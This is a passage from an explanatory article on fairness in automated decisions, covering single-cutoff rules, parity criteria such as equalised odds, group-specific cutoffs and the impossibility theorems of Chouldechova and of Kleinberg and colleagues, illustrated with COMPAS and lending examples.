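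They also prove that a profit-maximising bank with one cutoff never lowers a group's average score, provided that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. This condition is plausible for an ordinary bank, which loses the whole loan after a default but earns only interest after repayment. It could fail for a lender whose interest rates are high enough to make very risky loans profitable. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, it lends that group too little, so requiring equal selection rates or equal true positive rates is more likely to help.

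Their alternative to all these criteria is to choose the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. This requires a good prediction of how loans affect scores.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, show that considering future loans can also change the bank's best policy. Suppose an applicant has a 0.5 probability of repaying, and the bank earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $100 on a default. Lending to her today earns nothing on average. If she repays, and this raises her probability to 0.6, the next loan to her has an expected profit of $20. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Since she has an even chance of repaying, accepting her today adds $10 to the bank's expected later profit. The bank would therefore gain from accepting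 some applicants slightly below its present cutoff.

Valdrighi and colleagues conclude that a policy giving some weight to the worse-off group can eventually be better for both the bank and that group than one that ignores fairness. In US credit data, policies that gave fairness only a small weight turned out worse than fairer ones when the bank counted only its profits and losses on loans. They also warn that a decision-maker who counts accuracy instead can gain from defaults, because a borrower who defaults becomes a more obvious risk and is easier to classify correctly.

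This objection is strong against a cutoff based on immediate costs, but weaker against using the same cutoff for everyone. An applicant from group A with a repayment probability of 0.5 brings the same later profit as an applicant from the other group with that probability, unless repayment improves one group's prospects more than the other's. A defender of a single cutoff can therefore count the later effects as part of the benefit of each decision and lower the cutoff for everyone.

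Some long-term effects do depend on the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a model of the labour market by Hu and Chen in which easier standards for an under-represented group encourage its members to invest in training, until the separate standards are no longer needed. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that such effects could justify group-specific cutoffs, but add that the effects are hard to measure and that requiring equal error rates could make matters worse. The loans in the left-hand column of the table show how requiring equal selection rates can also make matters worse.

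### Choosing a whole group at once

Redefining costs and benefits does not justify a single cutoff in cases like university admissions, where students may learn more in a diverse class. Suppose a small seminar has two places and three applicants. Two applicants from group A have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 of completing it, and one from group B has a probability of 0.6. A single cutoff admits the two from group A, which gives 1.5 expected completions. If the teacher values a mixed class as much as 0.3 of an extra completion, admitting the applicants with 0.8 and 0.6 is better, because the total value is 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7 rather than 1.5.

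The rejected applicant had a better chance of completing the seminar than one of those admitted, which violates single-threshold fairness. The university can't fix this by applying a cutoff to each applicant's contribution to the class, because that contribution depends on who is already in the class. The applicant from group B adds 0.9 to a class that already has someone from group A, but only 0.6 to a class that already has someone from group B.

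Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single cutoff has limited use in such cases. They defend it as a good starting point when decisions are separate, but acknowledge that society might sometimes do better with different cutoffs for different groups. Their position is therefore weaker than the definition of single-threshold fairness, which uses "if and only if".

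## Equal selection rates and equal error rates, and the best rules that satisfy them

Critics of a single cutoff usually object that it affects groups differently. In the worked example, it produces selection rates of 70% and 30%, and FPRs of 50% and 16.7%. A *parity criterion* requires such a rate to be the same in every group. Many rules satisfy any given criterion, including the rule that flags nobody, so a decision-maker who adopts a criterion still has to find the most accurate rule that satisfies it. That rule almost always uses a different cutoff for each group.

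### Four criteria and the complaints they answer

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | The same condition as independence |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share flagged | D is independent of A |
| Equal opportunity | TPR, the share flagged among people with Y = 1 | D is independent of A among people with Y = 1 |
| Equal FPR, or predictive equality | Share flagged among people with Y = 0 | D is independent of A among people with Y = 0 |
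| Equalised odds | Both TPR and FPR | D is independent of A once Y is known |

*Statistical parity* addresses the complaint that one group gets too little of a benefit or too much of a burden, whatever the reason. It seems appropriate when nobody trusts the recorded outcomes. If two groups offend equally often but police arrest more of the offenders in one, equal selection rates remove the resulting difference in flag rates without anyone having to measure the bias. But statistical parity seems wrong when the groups' needs actually differ. A hospital that treated equal shares of men and women for breast cancer would overtreat men, undertreat women, or both.

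Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections to statistical parity. First, it allows a bank to choose carefully among applicants from one group and at random from the other, as long as it accepts the same share of each. A bank with little data on the second group can end up doing this without ill intent. Second, statistical parity rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ. In the worked example, a rule that flagged exactly the people with Y = 1 would flag 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The other three criteria permit that rule.

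Hardt and colleagues proposed *equal opportunity* for cases where Y = 1 is a good outcome and a flag is a benefit, such as a loan, a college place or a promotion. It addresses the complaint of people who would have repaid a loan but belong to a group whose good borrowers the bank refuses more often. It doesn't restrict decisions about people with Y = 0, so a bank could satisfy it while lending far more freely to future defaulters in one group, whose credit records would be damaged when they defaulted. The meaning of the criterion also depends on how Y is coded. If Y = 1 means reoffending, equal opportunity requires a court to detain the same share of future reoffenders in each group, but doesn't limit how often the court detains defendants who would not reoffend.

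*Equal FPR* protects harmless defendants, and ProPublica's case against COMPAS rested largely on this criterion. It suits detention and police searches, where being flagged is a burden and the worst mistake is to flag an innocent person. It is a poor fit for cancer screening, because a test could have equal false alarm rates across groups and still miss far more tumours in one of them.

*Equalised odds* addresses the complaint that either error rate is higher for one group. It seems appropriate for a diagnostic test when a false alarm leads to needless surgery, a missed case goes untreated, and doctors can later establish who was ill. It seems wrong if the test works better for one group and nobody can improve it for the other, because the hospital would then have to use the test less accurately for the first group without helping any patient in the second.

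People often settle for approximate equality. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, describe two common measures of statistical parity, the difference between the selection rates and their ratio. American employment guidelines use the ratio, with 80% as a rule-of-thumb minimum. In the worked example, the single cutoff gives a difference of 40 percentage points and a ratio of 43%.

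### Why one cutoff usually violates them

Let D be 1 for everyone whose true probability p is at least c. In each group,

selection rate = average of D,

TPR = average of p × D, divided by the base rate,

FPR = average of (1 − p) × D, divided by one minus the base rate.

The selection rate and the two error rates depend on how many people are above the cutoff, and the error rates also depend on how far above it they are. The base rate is only the average of p over the whole group, so two groups can have the same base rate and differ on all three other measures.

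Group B and a new group C each have 1,000 people and a base rate of 40%, but the probabilities in group B are more spread out. Group B has 400 people at 0.2, 300 at 0.4, 200 at 0.6 and 100 at 0.8. Group C has 100 people at 0.2, 800 at 0.4 and 100 at 0.6.

| | B, cutoff 0.5 | C, cutoff 0.5 | B, cutoff 0.3 | C, cutoff 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30% | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| FPR | 16.7% | 6.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
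| TPR | 50% | 15% | 80% | 95% |

With a cutoff of 0.5, people with Y = 0 are more likely to be flagged in group B. With a cutoff of 0.3, they are much more likely to be flagged in group C, because the cutoff has moved to the other side of the peak. The two groups may behave the same way, since group C's records may just contain less useful information, making most of its members look average. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two smooth risk curves that have the same average. Under a common cutoff, the group with more people at the high end has higher detention and false positive rates.

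Under a common cutoff, the groups' rates always match if their distributions of risk are identical, and they can also match by coincidence. Otherwise, moving the cutoff seldom makes them equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest raising it so that a court detains fewer harmless people of every race. In the worked example, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the FPR from 50% to 20% in group A and from 16.7% to 3.3% in group B. As with COMPAS, the gap shrinks in percentage points but grows as a ratio. Group A's FPR is three times group B's at the lower cutoff and six times at the higher one.

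### Why the best rule has a cutoff for each group

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule that satisfies statistical parity flags everyone whose probability is above a cutoff that depends only on their group. The best rule with equal FPR has the same form, though generally with different cutoffs. "Best" means the highest average of D × (p − c), the net benefit defined earlier, where c is the cost of a flag. The theorem assumes that probabilities are spread smoothly from 0 to 1, without large numbers of people at the same value.

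Under statistical parity, the best rule flags the riskiest people in each group, up to the required share. The earlier swapping argument for a fixed number of places applies within each group, because swapping two members leaves the group's selection rate unchanged.

Under equal FPR, the swap can't be one-for-one, because replacing a flagged low-risk person with a high-risk person lowers the FPR. Suppose a rule flags 30 people in group B with a score of 0.4 but leaves 90 people in the same group with a score of 0.8 unflagged. Each set contains 18 people with Y = 0, so the decision-maker can unflag the 30 and flag the 90 without changing the FPR. The number of true positives among them rises from 12 to 72.

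This swap is always worthwhile. The net benefit can be written as

(1 − c) × (share flagged) − (share flagged with Y = 0).

If the FPR stays the same, the second term stays the same, so flagging more people raises the benefit. Replacing low-risk people with high-risk people at the same FPR allows more people to be flagged, because each high-risk person adds less to the expected number of false positives. Such a swap is possible under any rule that is not a cutoff within each group. Since the swap preserves each group's FPR, the result also holds if the law allows the two rates to differ by some fixed amount.

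A similar swap works for equal opportunity. Replacing 100 flagged people at 0.4 with 50 people at 0.8 keeps the number of true positives at 40 and cuts the false positives from 60 to 10.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues extend the theorem to *conditional statistical parity*, which requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as the number of prior convictions. The best cutoff then depends on both the group and the number of convictions. They also discuss a proposal by Feldman and colleagues to replace each person's score with their percentile within their own group. A black defendant who is riskier than 90% of black defendants then gets the same score as a white defendant who is riskier than 90% of white defendants. A court that applied one cutoff to these percentiles would be using a different cutoff on the true probability for each group,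 even though it would appear to hold everyone to the same standard.

### How far to move each cutoff

Under statistical parity, the decision-maker still has to choose the common selection rate. Let w_A and w_B be the groups' shares of the population and k_A and k_B their cutoffs. If the decision-maker raises both selection rates by the same small amount, the newly flagged people are those just below the cutoffs, and the benefit changes in proportion to

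w_A × (k_A − c) + w_B × (k_B − c).

At the best selection rate this is zero, so the average of the two cutoffs, weighted by group size, equals the original cutoff c. Parity raises one cutoff and lowers the other, and the smaller group's cutoff moves further.

Menon and Williamson write the cutoffs in terms of λ, the weight that the decision-maker gives to parity compared with accuracy. For the difference in selection rates, with group A as the group selected more often, their result becomes

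k_A = c + λ × w_B and k_B = c − λ × w_A.

The distance between the cutoffs is λ. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, start instead from the largest gap in selection rates that the decision-maker will accept. For a decision-maker who wants the fewest mistakes, so that c is one half, their cutoffs are

k_A = 1/2 + t / (2 × w_A) and k_B = 1/2 − t / (2 × w_B),

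where t is the smallest number that brings the gap within the limit. Since the gap shrinks steadily as t grows, a computer can find t by repeated halving. The two pairs of formulas agree when λ = t / (2 × w_A × w_B).

In the worked example, the groups are equal in size and t is 0.1, which gives cutoffs of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. If group A made up 90% of the population and the cutoffs still had to be 0.2 apart, they would be 0.52 and 0.32, so group B's cutoff would be nine times as far from 0.5 as group A's. Changing the decision for one person moves the selection rate of a small group more than that of a large one, so changing decisions in the small group closes the gap with fewer mistakes. Members of a minority can therefore face a cutoff far from the most accurate one for them, while the majority's cutoff barely changes.

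Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, give corresponding formulas for the error rates. For equal opportunity, let q be the share of the whole population that belongs to a group and has Y = 1. The cutoffs are

k_A = q_A / (2 × q_A − t) and k_B = q_B / (2 × q_B + t).

For equal FPR, let r be the share that belongs to a group and has Y = 0. The cutoffs are

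k_A = (r_A + t) / (2 × r_A + t) and k_B = (r_B − t) / (2 × r_B − t).

In the worked example, q is 0.3 for group A and 0.2 for group B, and r is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B. With t at 0.1, both pairs of formulas again give cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.4. The three criteria share these cutoffs only because the example is symmetrical. They still lead to different decisions, because many people score exactly 0.6 or 0.4, and the share of them flagged depends on the criterion.

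Both papers prove that the loss from parity is convex, so each further equal reduction in the gap adds at least as much loss as the one before. The first decisions to change are those near the original cutoff, where each change loses little, so a decision-maker who accepts a small gap can often avoid much of the loss from exact equality.

### When the group is unknown, or there are more than two choices

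Some decision-makers cannot use group membership when they decide, either because the law forbids it or because they don't know it. Menon and Williamson show that the best rule then gives each person their own cutoff. Let g be the probability, given a person's features, that they belong to group A. Under statistical parity their cutoff is

c + λ × (g − w_A).

With λ at 0.2 and groups of equal size, the cutoff is 0.55 for a person whose features suggest a 75% chance of belonging to group A, and 0.45 for a person with a 25% chance. A rule that leaves out the group therefore still applies different cutoffs to different people, based on a guess about each person's group. The guess is sometimes wrong, so a member of group B whose features resemble those of group A gets the higher cutoff.

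In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend this to more than two choices, such as sending a patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. The best rule takes the probability that each choice is correct, adds an adjustment to each based on how much more or less likely than average the person is to belong to each group, and picks the choice with the highest total. Their proof does not require smoothly spread probabilities. Because the best adjustments are hard to learn from a limited sample, they instead choose at random, giving choices with higher totals a better chance. This makes the adjustments easier to compute, but two people with identical features may get different decisions.

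*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines when ordinary training can find these rules. Developers usually cannot minimise mistakes directly, so they minimise a smoother penalty and add a second penalty for unfairness. The paper gives conditions under which the resulting classifier makes the same decisions as the best rule. Song and colleagues tested their method on 150,000 credit records, aiming to equalise TPR between borrowers under 25 and older ones. Increasing the weight on fairness reduced the gap from 12.7 points to 0.15, but too large a weight widened it to 49 points.

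This test is weaker than it looks. Fewer than 1.4% of the borrowers were under 25, and the reported figures imply that only about 220 of these had Y = 1. A single borrower therefore changes their TPR by almost half a percentage point, so a gap of 0.15 points could easily be due to chance. Y = 1 also meant serious delinquency in these data, so the method made the lender equally good at detecting future defaulters in both age groups. That does not ensure that young people who would repay have an equal chance of a loan.

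### Equalised odds and the region both groups can reach

Equalised odds requires two rates to match at once, and separate cutoffs may not be enough. Hardt and colleagues solve this by adjusting the decisions after training, using only the score, the group and, where necessary, a lottery:

1. For each group, calculate the FPR and TPR at every cutoff, and plot each pair as a point, with FPR along the bottom and TPR up the side. The points form the group's *ROC curve*.
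2. Join neighbouring points with straight lines. A lottery between two cutoffs can produce any pair of rates on the line between them.
3. Shade the region below the curve and above the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The diagonal represents flagging people at random, and the shaded region contains every useful pair of rates that the score allows for that group.
4. Keep the part that lies within every group's region.
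5. In this overlap, choose the point with the lowest cost, and find the cutoff or lottery that reaches it in each group.

The worked example has these points, apart from (0, 0):

| People flagged | Group A: FPR, TPR | Group B: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 20%, 53.3% | 3.3%, 20% |
| 0.6 and above | 50%, 83.3% | 16.7%, 50% |
| 0.4 and above | 80%, 96.7% | 46.7%, 80% |
| Everyone | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

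The two groups share no points except the two ends, so fixed cutoffs can satisfy equalised odds only by flagging everyone or nobody. However, flagging a random share of the people in group B at 0.4 can achieve any point on the line from (16.7%, 50%) to (46.7%, 80%). One ninth of the way along is (20%, 53.3%), which is group A's first point. One solution is therefore to flag people in group A only at 0.8, and people in group B at 0.6 or above, plus a random one in nine of those at 0.4. Both groups then have an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 53.3%. Accuracy is 64% in group A, 69.3% in group B and 66.7% overall, compared with 70% overall under a single cutoff.

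The best rule that satisfies equalised odds makes about 667 mistakes among the 2,000 people. The two groups together have 1,000 people with Y = 0 and 1,000 with Y = 1, so when both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the number of mistakes is 1,000 × (1 + FPR − TPR). This number is smallest where TPR exceeds FPR by the most, and the largest difference in the overlap is one third.

When scores take many values, the curves are smooth, and fixed cutoffs equalize both error rates only where the curves cross. If a score predicts less well for one group, that group's curve may lie below the other everywhere. The decision-maker then has to randomize some decisions about the better-predicted group, raising its error rates to match the other group's. Hardt and colleagues found that American credit scores classify white borrowers more accurately than other borrowers. Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy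 because the groups need only have the same true positive rate, which is the height on the plot. With smooth curves, two fixed cutoffs can always achieve this.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this levelling down. The decision-maker's results are only as good as the score is for the worst-predicted group, which gives it a reason to collect better data on that group. The incentive works if better data exist and the decision-maker bears the loss. A bank loses money on worse decisions and may well collect better data, but a court that detains more harmless people bears little of the harm itself.

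### What adjustment after training can and cannot do

How well the method works depends on what the decision-maker can adjust. If they have only the yes-or-no decisions from a cutoff of 0.5, the best solution in the worked example removes a random quarter of the flags in group A and flags a random quarter of the unflagged people in group B. The FPR becomes 37.5% and the TPR 62.5% in both groups, but accuracy falls to 62.5%. The lottery now also affects people further from the cutoff. It unflags about 100 people in group A whose probability is 0.8 and flags about 100 in group B whose probability is 0.2.

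Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting a trained model adds no loss if its probabilities are the true ones, because some best rule under equalised odds or equal opportunity depends only on the probability and the group. If the estimates are close to the true probabilities, the extra loss is small. But a developer with a poor model may do better by building the criterion into training. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) cites an earlier proof by Woodworth and colleagues that adjusting a trained model cannot always reach the best accuracy under equalised odds.

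Adjustment lets a developer change the cutoffs in moments, for example when a regulator tightens the rules, without retraining the model. Sakata and Fukuchi try to keep this advantage while losing less accuracy. They train a model to transform people's features so that the estimated probabilities between the most accurate cutoff and the fairest one lie close to the fairest one. Allowing a small gap in selection rates then recovers more of the lost accuracy, because the decisions that change back are for people whose probabilities are far from one half. On four datasets, their method balanced accuracy and fairness better overall than adjusting an ordinary model, although on income data the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. The method would not help someone who knew the true probabilities, since separate cutoffs on those are already the best rule under statistical parity.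 It also does not yet cover equalised odds.

### Why several rules tie, and who bears the cost

In the worked example, each criterion has a range of best rules. The single cutoff of 0.5 selects 70% of group A and 30% of group B, and statistical parity requires these rates to be equal. The changes that add the fewest expected mistakes are unflagging people in group A at 0.6 and flagging people in group B at 0.4, which both add 0.2 per person. With 1,000 people in each group, closing the 40-point gap takes 400 of these changes, however they are divided between the groups, and adds 80 expected mistakes. Any common selection rate from 40% to 60% can be reached this way, with an accuracy of 66%. Rates outside that range also require changing decisions for people at 0.8 or 0.2, which adds 0.6 expected mistakes per person.

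Under equalised odds, the two groups' ROC curves coincide from (20%, 53.3%) to (46.7%, 80%). Moving up this segment means flagging one more person at 0.6 in group A for each extra person flagged at 0.4 in group B. The first removes 0.2 expected mistakes and the second adds 0.2, so the expected total stays the same. The rule described earlier, with a common FPR of one third, is at the midpoint. The table compares the two ends of each range.

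| | Single cutoff | Statistical parity, fewest flags | Statistical parity, most flags | Equalised odds, fewest flags | Equalised odds, most flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in A, in B | 700, 300 | 400, 400 | 600, 600 | 400, 333 | 667, 600 |
| FPR in A, in B | 50%, 16.7% | 20%, 26.7% | 40%, 46.7% | 20%, 20% | 46.7%, 46.7% |
| FNR in A, in B | 16.7%, 50% | 46.7%, 40% | 26.7%, 20% | 46.7%, 46.7% | 20%, 20% |
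| Accuracy | 70% | 66% | 66% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Ties this large occur when many people have exactly the same score. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) notes that the best fair rule is generally not unique for people exactly at the cutoff. When probabilities are smoothly spread, Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that only one rule is best under statistical parity or equal FPR. The ties here also depend on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a false negative is even slightly worse, the tied rules that flag the most people are better than the others.

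Rules with the same accuracy can harm very different people. Suppose a flag means detention and Y = 1 means reoffending. Under equalised odds with the fewest flags, the court detains 200 people who would not reoffend and releases 467 who would. With the most flags, it detains 467 who would not reoffend and releases 200 who would. Compared with a single cutoff, the first rule leads the court to release 300 more people in group A, each with a 60% chance of reoffending, and detain 33 more in group B, each with a 40% chance. Under the second, it releases 33 more in group A and detains 300 more in group B. Under both rules, the people newly detained are less likely to reoffend than those newly released.

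If a flag means a loan and Y = 1 means repayment, only people in group A lose loans. With the fewest flags, 300 of them lose loans, including 180 who would have repaid, while 33 people in group B gain loans. With the most flags, 33 people in group A lose loans and 300 people in group B gain them, including 180 who will default.

Statistical parity overshoots equal error rates here and reverses the original complaint. People with Y = 0 are now almost seven percentage points more likely to get a flag in group B than in group A, at either end of the range. The lotteries also create a complaint within group B, because they treat people with the same risk differently. Under the equalised-odds rule with the fewest flags, only one in nine members of group B with a score of 0.4 gets a flag.

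## The impossibility theorems and their proofs

The equalised-odds rule with the fewest flags gives both groups in the worked example an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 53.3%, but a flag no longer carries the same information in each group. In group A the rule flags 400 people, of whom 320 have the outcome, so the PPV is 80%. In group B it flags 333 people, of whom 213 have the outcome, so the PPV is 64%. Under the single cutoff the PPVs were 71.4% and 66.7%, so equalising the error rates more than tripled the gap. In 2016 several groups of researchers proved that no other rule could avoid this kind of conflict.

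### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova derived the conflict from the two-by-two table of decisions and outcomes. Take a group of N people with base rate b. (She writes p for the base rate, but here p already stands for one person's true probability.)

1. The group has b × N people with Y = 1, and the rule flags a share 1 − FNR of them. So TP = (1 − FNR) × b × N.
2. It has (1 − b) × N people with Y = 0, and the rule flags a share FPR of them. So FP = FPR × (1 − b) × N.
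3. PPV is TP / (TP + FP), which means that FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Dividing the second line by the first and substituting the third gives

FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The identity holds for any table with true positives, however the decisions were made. Suppose two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR. The last two factors are then the same for both, so the ratio of their FPRs equals the ratio of their odds, b / (1 − b). The odds are 1.5 in group A and 0.67 in group B, so group A's FPR would have to be 2.25 times group B's. Two groups with different base rates therefore cannot have the same PPV, FPR and FNR if the rule makes false positives.

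The exception is slightly broader than "perfect prediction", its usual description. A court that detained only defendants who were certain to reoffend would have an FPR of 0% and a PPV of 100% in every group, and it could still miss an equal, nonzero share of reoffenders in each. Requiring equal FOR as well leaves only perfect prediction, since by the same algebra equal FOR and equal error rates need a rule without false negatives. The broader exception rarely matters in practice. Nobody in the worked example has a true probability of 1, so any rule that flags a sizeable number of people will flag some with Y = 0.

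Rearranging the identity gives Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [b / (1 − b)] × [TPR / FPR].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio from the COMPAS dispute. Under the equalised-odds rule it is 53.3 / 20, or 2.67, in both groups. Group A goes from odds of 1.5 to 4, a probability of 80%, and group B goes from 0.67 to 1.78, a probability of 64%. If two groups start from different odds and the evidence is equally strong for both, they must end at different odds.

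In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending were 1.63 times as high for black defendants. If PPV and FNR had been equal across the two groups, the FPR would have been 63% higher for black defendants. It was actually 91% higher, mainly because COMPAS classified a larger share of black reoffenders than white reoffenders as high risk. Barenstein's correction lowers both base rates but raises the odds ratio to 1.73, which makes the conflict slightly worse.

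Chouldechova slightly overstates the case by calling the differences that ProPublica found a "direct consequence" of predictive parity and unequal base rates. The identity shows that some imbalance had to exist, but not how large it would be or which group would have more false positives. With equal PPV, the two FPRs could have been the same if COMPAS had missed 68% of black reoffenders and 48% of white ones, though few people would have considered that an improvement.

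She also expresses the imbalance as a difference in penalty length. If a flag adds a year to a defendant's penalty, the average penalty for people who will not reoffend differs between the groups by the gap in FPR times one year. In Broward County, black defendants who will not reoffend would receive about two and a half months more on average.

### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result before any cutoff comes in. They consider three conditions on a score:

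- Calibration by group, as defined earlier.
- Balance for the positive class: people with Y = 1 have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people with Y = 0 have the same average score in each group.

If a score is calibrated within each group, and the groups have equal average scores both among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0, then either the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. In the worked example, the scores are calibrated, but the two groups' average scores are 0.667 and 0.5 for people with Y = 1, and 0.5 and 0.333 for people with Y = 0.

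The proof uses only averages. Let m_1 be the average score of people with Y = 1 and m_0 the average score of people with Y = 0.

1. Take everyone in a group with score s. By calibration, a share s of them have Y = 1, so their scores add up to the number of them with Y = 1.
2. Adding over all scores, the group's total score equals its number of people with Y = 1. Its average score is therefore its base rate, b.
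3. The average score is also a mixture of the averages for the two classes, so (1 − b) × m_0 + b × m_1 = b.
4. Rearranging gives m_0 = [b / (1 − b)] × (1 − m_1).
5. If both balance conditions hold, m_0 and m_1 are the same for both groups, but b / (1 − b) is not, unless the base rates are equal. The equation can then hold for both groups only if 1 − m_1 = 0, which makes m_1 equal to 1 and m_0 equal to 0.
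6. No score is above 1 or below 0. An average of 1 therefore means that everyone with Y = 1 scores 1, and an average of 0 means that everyone with Y = 0 scores 0. That is perfect prediction.

On a graph of m_0 against m_1, step 4 gives each group a straight line: m_0 = 1.5 × (1 − m_1) for group A and m_0 = 0.67 × (1 − m_1) for group B. Improving a calibrated score moves a group along its line towards the perfect score, which is the only point where the two lines meet. If the groups had equal averages for Y = 1 anywhere else, group A's average for Y = 0 would be 2.25 times group B's. Improving the score while keeping the Y = 1 averages equal would lower both Y = 0 averages without changing their ratio.

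Kleinberg and colleagues allow the score to be randomized and the features to reveal a person's group. They also assume that the score's designer knows everyone's true probability, so better data or a better algorithm would not avoid the impossibility. Their example outside the courts is a disease that more women than men carry. Any test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must be miscalibrated for one sex, or give one sex higher scores on average among non-carriers or among carriers.

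In *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, McNamara (2019) trained a logistic regression on ProPublica's records. In the test data, 54.1% of black defendants and 39.9% of other defendants reoffended, and the model's average predictions were close to those rates, at 55.2% and 40.7%. Among people who did not reoffend, the average predictions were 47.8% for black defendants and 36.2% for others, and among those who did, they were 61.5% and 47.4%. Nobody had designed the model to treat the groups differently, but because its average predictions followed their different base rates, there had to be a gap between the groups among reoffenders, non-reoffenders or both.

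### The exceptions and the approximate version

When base rates are equal, the three conditions can all hold, but they don't have to. Groups B and C from the last section both have a base rate of 40%. If the true probabilities are used as scores, people with Y = 1 have an average score of 0.5 in group B and 0.42 in group C, because the probabilities vary less in group C. Giving everyone a score of 0.4 would satisfy all three conditions, but it wouldn't help a decision-maker distinguish between people.

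One less drastic solution gives a random fifth of group B their true probabilities and everyone else in that group a score of 0.4, which lowers group B's average score for people with Y = 1 to 0.42. The scores stay calibrated and both balance conditions hold, but this discards most of the information about group B. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the true probabilities fail the balance conditions, every score that meets all three conditions is less accurate than the true probabilities. If people with identical features must also get identical scores, even deciding whether an informative solution exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

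They also ask what happens if the three conditions hold only approximately, within a factor of 1 ± ε. Either the base rates then differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of people with Y = 1 is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

For a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105, so the base rates must be within 10.5 percentage points of each other, or people with Y = 1 must have an average score of nearly 0.9 or higher. Outside these cases, meeting the criteria even approximately is impossible, but the bound weakens quickly as the tolerance grows. At 10%, f is 0.54, which excludes almost nothing. For base rates of 60% and 40% and scores as imprecise as those in the worked example, the theorem rules out only tolerances below about 2.6%. The equation in step 4 is more useful for judging a particular score because it gives the exact trade-off between the two averages.

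### How the two theorems differ

Writers often cite the two results together as "the impossibility theorem". They are about different things.

| | Chouldechova | Kleinberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | yes-or-no decisions | scores |
| What a flag or score must mean | equal PPV | calibration by group |
| What must be equal within each outcome | the share flagged | the average score |
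| Exceptions | equal base rates, or no false positives | equal base rates, or perfect prediction |

Calibrated scores can still produce unequal PPV, as they did with the single cutoff in the worked example. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal error rates either. Suppose that everyone with Y = 0 in one group scores 0.4, while half of those with Y = 0 in another group score 0.2 and half score 0.6. Both averages are 0.4, but a cutoff of 0.5 gives the first group an FPR of 0% and the second an FPR of 50%. Error rates can also be equal when average scores are not, since the equalised-odds rule gave the two groups equal error rates without changing their scores.

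The theorems overlap when a score has only two values. Kleinberg and colleagues note that one can treat a decision as a score that gives every flagged person the outcome rate among flagged people (the PPV) and every unflagged person the rate among unflagged people (the FOR). Calibration by group then requires equal PPV and equal FOR, and the balance conditions require equal TPR and equal FPR. By their theorem, full predictive parity therefore conflicts with equalised odds. Chouldechova's result is stronger in one respect, because it reaches nearly the same conclusion without requiring equal FOR.

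ProPublica objected to decisions based on a cutoff between 4 and 5, so Chouldechova's identity applies directly to its complaint. Flores and colleagues defended the scores themselves, but the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to COMPAS ranks only after someone converts each rank into an outcome rate.

### Flagging in proportion to the outcome

Another natural test compares groups by the ratio of people flagged to people who turn out to have Y = 1. For COMPAS this ratio was 1.14 for black defendants and 0.88 for white defendants, the mismatch behind ProPublica's complaint about "too many" flags. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) proves that if base rates differ and the rule makes both kinds of mistake, then satisfying any one of equal error rates, equal predictive values (PPV and FOR) and equal ratios rules out the other two.

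His proof that equal error rates conflict with equal ratios starts from

flagged / (people with Y = 1) = TPR + FPR × (1 − b) / b.

If TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, the right-hand side still depends on the base rate. Under the equalised-odds rule above, the ratio is 0.67 in group A and 0.83 in group B. Exchanging the roles of flags and outcomes gives a matching equation with PPV, FOR and the selection rate. By that equation, if both groups had the same predictive values and the same ratio, they would also have the same selection rate, and therefore the same base rate.

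The ratio Miconi presents for COMPAS equals TPR / PPV, so two groups with equal PPV have equal ratios whenever their TPRs match. He notes that TPR, PPV and the ratio can all be equalised if FPR and FOR are allowed to differ, yet he presents the COMPAS ratios as exactly what the theorem predicts. In Broward County the ratios differ because COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and 52% of white ones, a difference that equal PPV did not require.

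### Statistical parity against equalised odds

Statistical parity conflicts with calibration immediately. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the averages differ whenever the base rates do. Its conflict with equalised odds follows from the formula for the selection rate,

selection rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR.

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's formula from the other's gives

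gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates.

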